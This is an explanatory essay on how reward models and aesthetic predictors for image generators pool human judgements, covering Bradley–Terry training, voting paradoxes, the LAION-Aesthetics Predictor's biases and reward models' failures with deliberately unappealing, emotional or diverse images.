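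The images compared in preference fine-tuning often span a narrow range too. If the rating studies are a guide, private taste and noise should account for more of the variance in ratings of competent pictures made for one prompt than in ratings of a varied set of photographs.

An earlier version of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings on a multi-point scale. Percentages from rating studies therefore may not apply exactly to choices between pairs of images, which developers use to train many reward models.

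### Who does the rating

Most of the figures above come from Viennese students, American online workers and Australian twins, and people elsewhere may agree with one another more or less than they do. Higashi could compare groups directly for art, because 129 university students in Japan and China had rated 2,345 of the artworks in the larger collection. These students differed from one another much less than people in the other sample did. Among the students, 3.1% had preferences that ran against the group's overall, compared with 9.6% in the other sample. Using 100 of a person's ratings to learn their taste raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.028 for the students, compared with 0.123 for the other sample.

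The difference remained large when Higashi cut the other sample to the same size as the student sample, so the smaller number of students doesn't explain it. But he could not tell whether it came from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. The 28% who leaned towards abstract art came from one group of raters, so another group looking at the same paintings might contain far fewer.

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) covers more countries but simpler material. It draws on 401,403 judgements of systematically varied shapes, colours and sounds by 4,835 people in ten countries. People in different cultures consistently preferred symmetrical shapes. They also liked broadly similar categories of colour, but differed in how they preferred colours to relate to one another. People who agree about such elements may still disagree about whole pictures, which also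 carry meanings and associations.

Sampling also affects what counts as private taste. If everyone in one country likes a certain palette and everyone in another dislikes it, that preference counts as shared taste in a study of either country but as private taste in a study that pools them. This is because the person × picture term includes any stable disagreement, whether between individuals or whole populations. A high private share therefore doesn't prove that every viewer needs a different score.

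### When noise looks like private taste

Low agreement between people is weak evidence of private taste on its own, because it can also arise when each person's ratings are inconsistent. *Quantifying idiosyncratic and shared contributions to judgment* (2020) compared three kinds of image. People's judgements of faces were consistent over repeated ratings and agreed with other people's. Their judgements of objects were also consistent but agreed little with other people's, as one would expect if private taste were strong. Their judgements of complex patterns were neither consistent nor in agreement with other people's, so much of the disagreement about patterns was noise.

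Repeating the ratings does not fully separate lasting taste from passing reactions. Brielmann and Pelli's 59 raters judged the photographs in two blocks of one session, so they may have remembered some of their first answers. That would make passing reactions look stable, so the estimate of 47% for private taste may be too high. The studies by Hönekopp and by Leder and colleagues left a week between ratings, which makes remembering harder. Bignardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which reduces noise in the estimates of taste but leaves out the least consistent viewers.

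Random variation in each person's ratings cannot explain most of the disagreement about art. In Leder and colleagues' study, women's ratings of paintings correlated at about 0.71 with their own ratings a week later, but at only about 0.2 with one another's. Vessel and colleagues found that people were as consistent in their own ratings of buildings as of landscapes, although they agreed with one another less about buildings.

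Identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average across abstract images, scenes and faces, compared with 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of similar age. Random noise in the ratings would not make relatives more alike than strangers, so some of the disagreement between strangers must reflect lasting differences in taste. But the gaps are small, and even people with nearly identical genes and a shared upbringing often disagree about which pictures they like.

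## How judgements become one number, and what averaging discards

Psychologists who study taste keep each person's ratings separate, so they can see how much people differ. Developers of reward models usually pool everyone's judgements and fit a single score to them. Some use ratings of single images, but most now use choices between two images.

### Fitting a score to average ratings

To build a rating predictor, developers ask people to rate pictures, say from 1 to 10, and train a network to output a number s close to those ratings. Training typically minimises the squared error. For any one picture, the average error over its raters splits into two parts:

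average of (s − rating)² = (s − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings

The network can only reduce the first part, which reaches zero when s equals the mean rating. The variance, which measures how much the raters disagree, does not affect the score. In the night-street example, the dark street's ratings have a mean of 6.2 and a variance of 3.36. The street would get the same score if all ten viewers had rated it 6.2. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learned from ratings of both photographs and generated images, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

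An average rating does reflect how strongly people feel. If the three viewers who dislike the neon street rated it 1 instead of 4, its mean would drop from 6.8 to 5.9 and the dark street would then rank higher, although seven of the ten viewers would still prefer neon. That ranking is fair only if everyone uses the scale in the same way, but some people rate more generously than others.

### Fitting a score to choices

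Choices between two images avoid the problem of generous raters. The annotator sees two images made for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model then relates these choices to the images' scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The gap can also be calculated from people's choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If three people choose A for every one who chooses B, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

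Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser) = ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

If the winner's score is 2 points higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down much harder. The supplement to *HPSv3*, a reward model from 2025, shows that several other reward models were trained to minimise this same expression, although their developers wrote it in a different form.

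The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, because annotators never compare images across prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The annotators' choices therefore can't show whether a picture of a street made for one prompt is better than a picture of a cat made for another.

### Who judged, and how often they agreed

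Three reward models from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the judgements the models were trained on.

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues worked with a professional annotation company. Applicants took a test, and those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators were not hired. Each prompt went to one annotator, and an inspector checked the work. When the researchers measured agreement on 40 other prompts, pairs of annotators preferred the same image 65.3% of the time.

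*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people using a free web app to make pictures for themselves. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set for the paper's model, PickScore, contains 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users. To measure human performance, the researchers asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a user had chosen. These guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scored above 50% because a guess earned half a point when only the user or only the guesser called a tie.

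Wu and colleagues hired 57 people without special training in art to annotate images for HPSv2. The annotators ranked small groups of images, which yielded 798,090 pairwise choices. Ten people judged each group in the test set, but only one judged each group in the training set.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each new pair of images for HPSv3. To qualify, these judges had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The dataset also includes choices by users of the image generator Midjourney.

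| Reward model | Who judged | Comparisons | Agreement between people | Accuracy on its own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Trained annotators | 136,892 | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| PickScore (2023) | App users, for their own prompts | 583,747 | 68.0% (outsiders guessing users' choices) | 70.5% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 57 hired annotators | 798,090 | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 76.5% | 76.9% |

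The agreement figures cannot be compared across rows. For example, Ma and colleagues report 59.9% agreement for HPSv2's data, while Wu and colleagues reported 78.1%, so the two teams must have measured it differently.

PickScore and HPSv2 both predict a person's choice better than another person does, which Kirstain and colleagues call "superhuman performance". A score can do this just by predicting the majority. Suppose 80% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time, because both choose A in 64% of cases and both choose B in 4%. A score that always favours A matches a random person 80% of the time, but it is always wrong about the other 20% of people. Wu and colleagues explain HPSv2's result the same way, saying that a model trained on many annotators learns their average preference. Kirstain and colleagues add that the outsiders who predicted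 a user's choice did not know what the user had in mind.

Accuracy also depends on how different the images are. In HPSv2's test set, people agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. They agreed only 65.2% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. HPSv2's accuracy dropped similarly, from 98.8% to 72.0%. Its overall accuracy of 83.3% therefore includes many easy cases.

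A newer test more closely resembles preference fine-tuning, where the images usually come from one generator. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of images from the generator SDXL and averaged several people's judgements of each pair. With ties left out, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 agreed with the averaged verdict only 56% to 58% of the time, and the paper's own model agreed 59.5% of the time. The paper's annotators gave matching answers 89% of the time when asked narrow yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether its details were refined. Some of that agreement came from their instructions, which included more than ten examples for each judgement.

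Scores also depend on who judged the images and what instructions they were given. Ma and colleagues trained the same network separately on the data from ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2. Each version was the most accurate of the three on its own dataset's test. For instance, the version trained on Pick-a-Pic scored 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test, while the other two scored 64.4%. If all three groups of judges had shared one general human preference, the source of the data should have mattered less, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and images.

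### A split vote and a mild preference

Suppose people choose between two styles, A and B, and 55% of the choices go to A. The average loss for a score gap g is

−0.55 ln P(A beats B) − 0.45 ln P(B beats A)

This is smallest when the model predicts a 55% chance for A, which requires g = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. At least three different populations would produce that gap:

- 55 people in 100 always choose A, and 45 always choose B.
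- All 100 people are nearly indifferent, and each chooses A 55% of the time.
- Ten people always choose A, and the other 90 choose at random.

A generator that always produces A fails 45 people every time in the population with firm opinions, but fails nobody by much in the nearly indifferent one. The pooled choices are the same in both cases, so a larger network or more data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two populations.

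Repeated choices by the same people can help to separate private taste from noise, as repeated ratings do, but only if the dataset records who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic does, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses its anonymous user identifiers to train and test personal scores for the 631 users with the most comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made each choice, and they concede that it is usually hard to tell whether people's choices differ because of "noise or disagreement of aesthetic criterion". Developers could therefore avoid part of this loss of information by recording who made each choice.

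Developers sometimes discard disagreement on purpose. Of the pairs they newly annotated, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. In one of their examples, eight votes out of nine gave a confidence of 98%. The filter removes careless judgements, but also the pairs on which people with different tastes would split. HPSv3 also predicts a spread around each score, which Ma and colleagues introduced to cope with unreliable labels. Predicting the spread raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test from 70.6% to 72.8%. The spread could in principle capture disagreements about taste too, but the filter leaves fewer of them to learn from.

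Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on ImageReward that one model cannot represent the full variety of people's tastes, and they suggest training several.

### When the compromise wins

With three or more images, pooling judgements can favour an image that few people like best. Suppose a generator makes a painterly image (P), a conventional one (C) and a monochrome one (M) for the same prompt, and viewers rank them as follows.

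| Share of viewers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | P | C | M |
| 40% | M | C | P |
| 20% | C | P | M |

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an image two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. On average, C gets 1.2 points, P 1.0 and M 0.8. C, the conventional image, wins although 80% of viewers prefer one of the others.

A reward model trained on these viewers' choices would rank the images in the same order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count when the data pools choices from people with different preferences. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of beating the other options, which gives the same order as counting points. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each option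 any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

After training, each image's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. The predicted number of wins rises with the score, so the image that wins more often must have the higher score. The fitted scores here are about 0.27 for image C, 0 for P and −0.27 for M.

Datasets vary in how well they meet the assumption of even comparisons. Wu and colleagues turned each ranking of four images into all six possible pairs, so each image in a group is compared equally often. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the preferred image stays on the screen and is compared with a new one, so winners appear in more comparisons than losers, and the link to the Borda count is only approximate.

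The compromise, C, can be a good choice. Suppose each viewer values a favourite at 10, a last choice at 0 and a second choice at some number in between. If second choices are worth more than about 3.3, C gives viewers more satisfaction on average than either other image. If they are worth less, P does better. The rankings do not record how much viewers value their second choices. In either case, a generator that offered all three images would let every viewer have their favourite.

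Images that divide people can lose even more. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everybody. Each option from 0.8 upwards is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the other half. An option at 0.9 has an average value of 0.9, higher than any uncontroversial option, but its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as for an option worth 0.4 to everyone. Ordinary preference training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

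They also found that pooling does no such harm when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. Preference training then generally ranks options by their average value, as training on ratings would. Pictures often don't meet that condition. In Pombo and colleagues' experiment, the bull terrier and the bookshop had similar average ratings, but people disagreed much more about the dog.

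Counting votes can also protect people from a small group with extreme tastes. If three viewers could make the neon street lose by rating it 1 instead of 4, they would have a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme opinions, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it too can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

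Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no perfect method exists for combining people's rankings into a collective one. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. It shows that no method can always produce a consistent collective ranking while also meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
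- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about A and B. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer image A to image B, so A wins. The developer then adds a third image, B2, a slightly worse version of B in the same style. The 60% now rank the images A, B, B2, and the other 40% rank them B, B2, A. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, B averages 1.4 points, A 1.2 and B2 0.4. B now beats A, although no viewer has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

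A reward model trained evenly on all three pairs would also rank B first. Its ranking of two styles can therefore depend on which other images the developer happened to include. This could easily happen, because generators can produce any number of near-copies.

Arrow's theorem proves that a perfect method is impossible for some combinations of rankings. It does not establish how often those combinations occur or how much harm they do, so it does not show that a shared score is useless. It also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. Averaging people's ratings meets conditions like Arrow's if an 8 means the same thing for everyone.

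The theorem is also less of a problem when tastes follow a simple pattern. Suppose images lie along a line, like the range from abstract to figurative art in Higashi's data, and each viewer likes an image less the further it is from their favourite point. Majority votes between pairs of images then give a consistent ranking.

The example with P, C and M fits this pattern, with C in the middle. C beats both P and M by 60% to 40%. So 80% of viewers miss out on their favourite because the generator has to give everyone the same image, not because of Arrow's theorem. A generator that gives different people different images needs no collective ranking, so the theorem does not apply to it.

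### How much satisfaction a single score can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far training on pooled choices can fall short of satisfying people on average. They had language models in mind, but their mathematics covers any set of options that people compare in pairs. Each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses between two options according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

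P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

β measures how reliably people's choices follow their values. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any generator could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average value.

For example, suppose β = 5 and three viewers in ten value the dark street at 1 and the neon street at 0, while the other seven value the neon street at 0.2 and the dark street at 0. The three choose the dark street 99% of the time, and the seven choose the neon street 73% of the time. The neon street wins about 51% of all comparisons, so it gets the higher score, even though its average value is 0.14 and the dark street's is 0.30.

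The score is wrong because choices understate strong preferences. The three viewers' preference is five times as strong as the others', but their choice rate cannot be five times as far from 50%, because no one can choose an image more than 100% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2, which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Standard training with a reward model has a distortion of at least about β. If training must also keep the generator close to its base model, as developers usually require, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can have no limit if the pairs that people compare are not drawn independently. Training directly on pairs, without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in their analysis.

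These figures describe the worst possible distribution of tastes, so they do not show how much satisfaction the users of any actual image generator lose. Estimating that loss would require measuring how strong people's preferences are, which pooled choices do not reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can always recover the ranking by average value from such choices, no matter how many it has. Collecting many comparisons from each person would make the problem easier. An average can also hide a group that fares badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion at the group level.

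Nash learning looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a single score. It achieves the best possible guarantee, about β/2, even when the generator has to stay close to its base model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to diffusion models and trains on Pick-a-Pic.

Better guarantees for average satisfaction do not necessarily bring more variety. If nothing limits how far the generator can move from its base model, Nash learning always produces the conventional image C in the example above, because a majority prefers C to each rival. When 55% of choices favour style A, it always produces A. It mixes outputs only when no single one beats or ties with all the others. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model therefore does not by itself meet the critics' demand that minorities be able to get the images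 they like.

### Scores that read the prompt

Defenders of a single score can reply that most of these examples leave out the prompt. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 all take the prompt as an input, so the same image can get a high score for one request and a low score for another. People with different tastes can then share a reward model, as long as they describe what they want in the prompt.

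Suppose that 55% of people prefer style A when the prompt does not mention style. Some users start asking for style B by name, and they choose the B image 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives B a lead of ln(95/5), or about 2.9, on prompts that ask for it. A keeps its lead of 0.20 on prompts that do not mention style, but this mild majority preference no longer overrides a minority's explicit request.

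This works only if the training data contain such requests and the judges reward images that comply with them. HPSv2's data meet neither condition. Before generating the images, Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove most of the style words from users' prompts. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting", among other styles. ChatGPT reduced this to a request for a regal depiction of Isis.

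Wu and colleagues removed users' style words because they often contradicted one another, and some worked only for generators trained on particular websites. But this also removed many opportunities to learn that different people want different looks. The researchers then told annotators to choose the more attractive and better-made image even if the other matched the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when the two were about equally appealing.

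ImageReward similarly instructed annotators to put realism and harmlessness above matching the text in most cases. Under rules like these, an attractive image in the wrong style can rank above a less attractive one in the right style, and the model learns to score it higher.

Pick-a-Pic is better suited to the task, because its users wrote their own prompts and could choose the image closer to what they wanted. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than a general image-text matching model did, sometimes "at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". The dataset is still in use. *FestDPO* (2026) describes an enlarged version with 851,293 pairs, and HPSv3's training data include 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

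Developers can also change what each training pair compares. Usually a pair has one prompt and two images, so a model can often predict the winner from looks alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* adds pairs with one image and two prompts, one correct and one incorrect. Because the image is the same for both prompts, its looks can't decide the winner, and the model has to learn which prompt describes it.

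A reward model trained on a mixture of both kinds of pair became better at matching images with prompts and at predicting people's preferences. This suggests that respecting the prompt need not reduce general appeal. The added pairs covered objects, their positions and their number, but developers could apply the same method to style. For example, they could pair the dark street with "a grainy film noir still" as the correct prompt and "a bright neon street" as the incorrect one.

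Reading the prompt helps less when users do not describe what they want. Kirstain and colleagues note that users may start with an incomplete idea and leave details out of the prompt. The outsiders in their study saw the same prompts as PickScore but guessed users' choices only moderately better than chance. Some of those errors must come from users' inconsistency, but users evidently also left a good deal out of their prompts.

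People may be unable to put their taste into words, or may not know what they like until they see it. If someone who loves neon and someone who loves film noir both ask for "a street at night", a single score ranks a neon image and a noir image in the same order for both people.

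## Whose taste the scores in use contain, and what they reward

A single score may favour the neon street or the noir one, depending on who judged the training images and what the model learned from their judgements. Researchers have studied these influences in several widely used scores. The best documented score is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which many researchers still use to grade generated pictures.

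### The making of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, in 2021. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) presented models that predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image" on a scale from 1 to 10. The first version was a linear formula fitted to 5,000 ratings of generated images. Its input was a list of numbers summarising each image, produced by CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions.

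Developers mostly adopted a later version, a small neural network that also works from CLIP's summary. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed its history from the code, the datasets, the announcement and a ten-minute video that they found through an old message on LAION's public chat server. Schuhmann had trained the network on three collections:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
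|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Source of the images | An online photography contest | Image generators | The web |
| Raters | Members of the contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average number of ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

The predictor learned from each image's average rating, and Schuhmann included each collection once. A photograph's average from 210 votes therefore counted as much as one volunteer's rating of a generated image, and a single Simulacra rating had about 175 times the influence of a single AVA vote. Fifty volunteers gave 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings. If they spread their ratings evenly over the images, those fifty people determined roughly 30% of all the scores the predictor learned from.

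The raters also resembled one another. The contest site was in English, and its votes date from 2002 to 2012, when most internet users lived in western countries. The Simulacra documentation warns that its participants were largely western, educated and rich, and that their feedback would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". This description is the compiler's informed guess, since nobody surveyed the participants.

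Schuhmann chose the network's design because it worked best for him "just from visual inspection", and he chose the mix of datasets by his own "subjective taste". He presented the predictor as a first attempt, encouraged others to try larger datasets and asked for volunteers to carry on the work. In a later post on LAION's site, *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky called the training sets limited and announced a crowdsourcing project to collect more ratings. But LAION had released no new aesthetic model by January 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues.

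AVA contained information that the predictor never used. Members of the contest site judged each photograph against the theme of a contest, such as skyscapes, and photographs for themes like fear tended to get lower votes. The predictor isn't given the theme, so it may learn to give frightening pictures lower scores. AVA's creators also published the full spread of votes for every photograph, and found that the photographs that divided voters most were often unconventional, for example in technique. The predictor was trained only on the average votes, although with some 200 votes per photograph it could have learned to estimate the spread too.

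### What the predictor makes of museum art

Researchers commonly treat a predicted score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 177 reached 6.5. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for their landscapes, made 55 of the 177. No work from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, Greek and Roman art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6.5.

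Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western taste. The museum scores support that reading only in part. The departments without high scores hold many statues, vessels and other objects, and European objects scored no better. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, and no medieval work did. The researchers suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures, which would explain much of the gap between departments.

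Their second collection, WikiArt, allows a fairer comparison because it consists of 81,444 images of visual art, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to mid-1900s.

| Works in WikiArt | Number | Median score | Number at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
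| Works by Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Works by Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Works by Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cortès and Antoine Blanchard both painted French city streets. Of Blanchard's 170 works, 168 are above the threshold. These two minor painters account for about one in six of the WikiArt images that reach 6.5.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism", and note that about 60% of its training images were photographs. Photorealism is not quite the right word, because high scores go more reliably to recognisable places and people than to photographic accuracy. Hokusai's prints are far from photographic, and the Impressionist works in WikiArt have a slightly higher median score than the Realist ones, 5.89 against 5.87.

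A low score for abstract art could still correctly predict the average rating, since most of Higashi's art raters preferred figurative paintings. The harm comes from using the score as a threshold. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, so a developer who filters at that level removes all of them, including any that the minority who lean towards abstract art would have chosen.

Taylor and colleagues also checked the captions of the 1.2 billion web images that LAION had released with scores of at least 4.5. Images whose captions mention women scored at least 6.5 more often than chance would predict, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people did so less often. This evidence is indirect, because captions with the word "woman" may accompany posed portraits more often than captions with the word "man", and the predictor gives portraits high scores anyway.

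### Asking reward models for ugly pictures

The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot distinguish a deliberately harsh picture from a failed one. Most reward models do use the prompt. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the poster for a position paper, tests whether this helps when somebody asks for an image that is not pretty.

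The researchers used 300 anti-aesthetic prompts for images such as a blurry, noisy pizza or a scene in flat, muddy colours. A generator made one image from each prompt and another from an ordinary version of the same request. The reward model then scored both images against the anti-aesthetic prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, to identify which image fitted that prompt better, and dropped ties.

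| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | No | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |

BLIP, like CLIP, is a general model for matching images with text. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picked the same image as Qwen3-VL. AUROC is the chance that a model leans more towards the anti-aesthetic image in a pair where that image is the right answer than in a pair where it is the wrong answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

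HPSv3, the newest of these reward models, did worse than a coin toss on both measures. Every preference-trained model did worse than both matching models, which suggests that the prompts were not too hard to understand.

CLIP's reported accuracy and F1 score together imply that the anti-aesthetic image was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more. A rule that always picked that image would therefore have higher accuracy than every preference-trained model. So accuracy here mostly measures how often a model ranks the requested ugly picture above the unrequested pretty one. That is close to what the critics want to know, but it doesn't show that the model can tell good ugly pictures from bad ones. AUROC is better suited to that question, since a rule that always picked the anti-aesthetic image would score 0.5, but the estimate depends on the small number of pairs in which the ordinary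 image won.

The right answers come from a language model, Qwen3-VL. Guo and colleagues compared its ratings with people's and found strong agreement, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-Chat, which they used as a second judge, matched Qwen3-VL in 85.3% of pairs, about as often as PickScore did, though they lowered that figure by counting GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the ordinary image. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tested 19 models that process both images and text and found stereotyped aesthetic judgements, especially from the smaller ones. However, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL only which image followed the request, which is a narrower question than one of taste.

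The comparison also favours BLIP and CLIP because they were built to pick the image that fits the text, while a reward model has to weigh that fit against general appeal. The result shows that reward models often score the more appealing image higher even when the user has asked for an unappealing one. ImageReward comes closest to a before-and-after test because it was built on BLIP, and its accuracy is 20 percentage points below BLIP's. Guo and colleagues do not include HPSv3 among the models they trace back to CLIP or BLIP, so its failure cannot be measured against a starting point in the same way.

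The differences between reward models fit their annotators' instructions. PickScore, trained on users' choices for their own prompts, did far better than HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, whose annotators put attractiveness first. There are too few models to prove that the instructions caused the gap, but a single score doesn't have to produce one as large as HPSv3's.

### Unhappy faces, blurred photographs and paintings

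In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated a picture of a happy person and used an image editor to make the person sad, angry or afraid, changing as little else as possible. A reward model passed if it gave the unhappy version the higher score when the prompt described that emotion.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
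| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the smiling face higher 81% of the time. However, the happy picture was always the original and the unhappy ones were always edits. A study of skin tone described below found that some scorers give edited pictures lower scores whatever the edit, which would count against the unhappy faces here. This penalty seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since HPSv2 still scored the sad face higher 88% of the time.

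For a test on real photographs, they returned to AVA, whose contest themes, such as motion blur and image grain, make it likely that a flaw is intentional. A language model searched the collection, and a second one filtered the results to 2,928 photographs and wrote two captions for each, one that mentioned the style and one that didn't. A generator made a clean picture from the caption that didn't mention the style. HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that asked for the style. On a scale that usually runs from about 0 to 15, the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of worn film and other analogue damage, and about 8 for intentional blur and for extreme exposure.

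This test is the strongest in one respect, because HPSv3's training data included real photographs as high-quality examples. But the pictures in each pair differ in sharpness as well as in source, since one is a photograph and the other is generated. A control pairing a sharp photograph with a sharp generated image would have shown how much of the gap comes from the difference in source alone.

The researchers also scored about 10,000 paintings with captions written by a language model. The average was 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, and some paintings scored below zero. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so mismatched captions apparently did not cause the low scores.

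These figures support less than they seem to. Because annotators never compare images across prompts, training does not determine how a score for *The Scream* should compare with a leaderboard average. Paintings may also be too unlike the photographs and generated images the model was trained on. A low score for Matisse may therefore mean only that HPSv3 cannot score such pictures reliably, not that its annotators would have disliked them. In either case, a developer who used HPSv3 to filter paintings would discard the Matisse.

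### Race, sex and attractive faces

Taste in style is hard to separate from bias when the picture shows a person. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues studied how raising a picture's score changes the people in it. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise step by step until the finished image scores higher.

In one experiment, they searched for noise that produced a person of a particular race from a prompt that mentioned only an occupation, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They then raised the score and classified the person's race again. With HPS as the score, the classifier labeled the person White in 86.1% of the images that had originally shown a Black person. The figure was 80.5% with ImageReward, 32.8% with CLIP, 8.0% with PickScore and 5.7% with the LAION predictor. It was 10.4% for a control that only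 increased fine detail.

PickScore did well in that test but had the worst result in another. When the researchers raised the PickScore of full-body pictures of people, the share that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of matched images that differed mainly in the race and sex of the person. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the scores tended to favour whichever sex holds most of those jobs in American labour statistics. A model that has learned that nurses are usually women gives a picture of a male nurse a lower score than an equally good picture of a female nurse.

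The race classifier uses CLIP to compare each generated face with photographs of real people who had stated their own race, and its errors could affect the percentages. The researchers also tested only fast one-step generators and had just 78 starting images of Latino people. These limitations do not as easily explain the large differences between reward models, because all the models were tested with the same classifier and generators.

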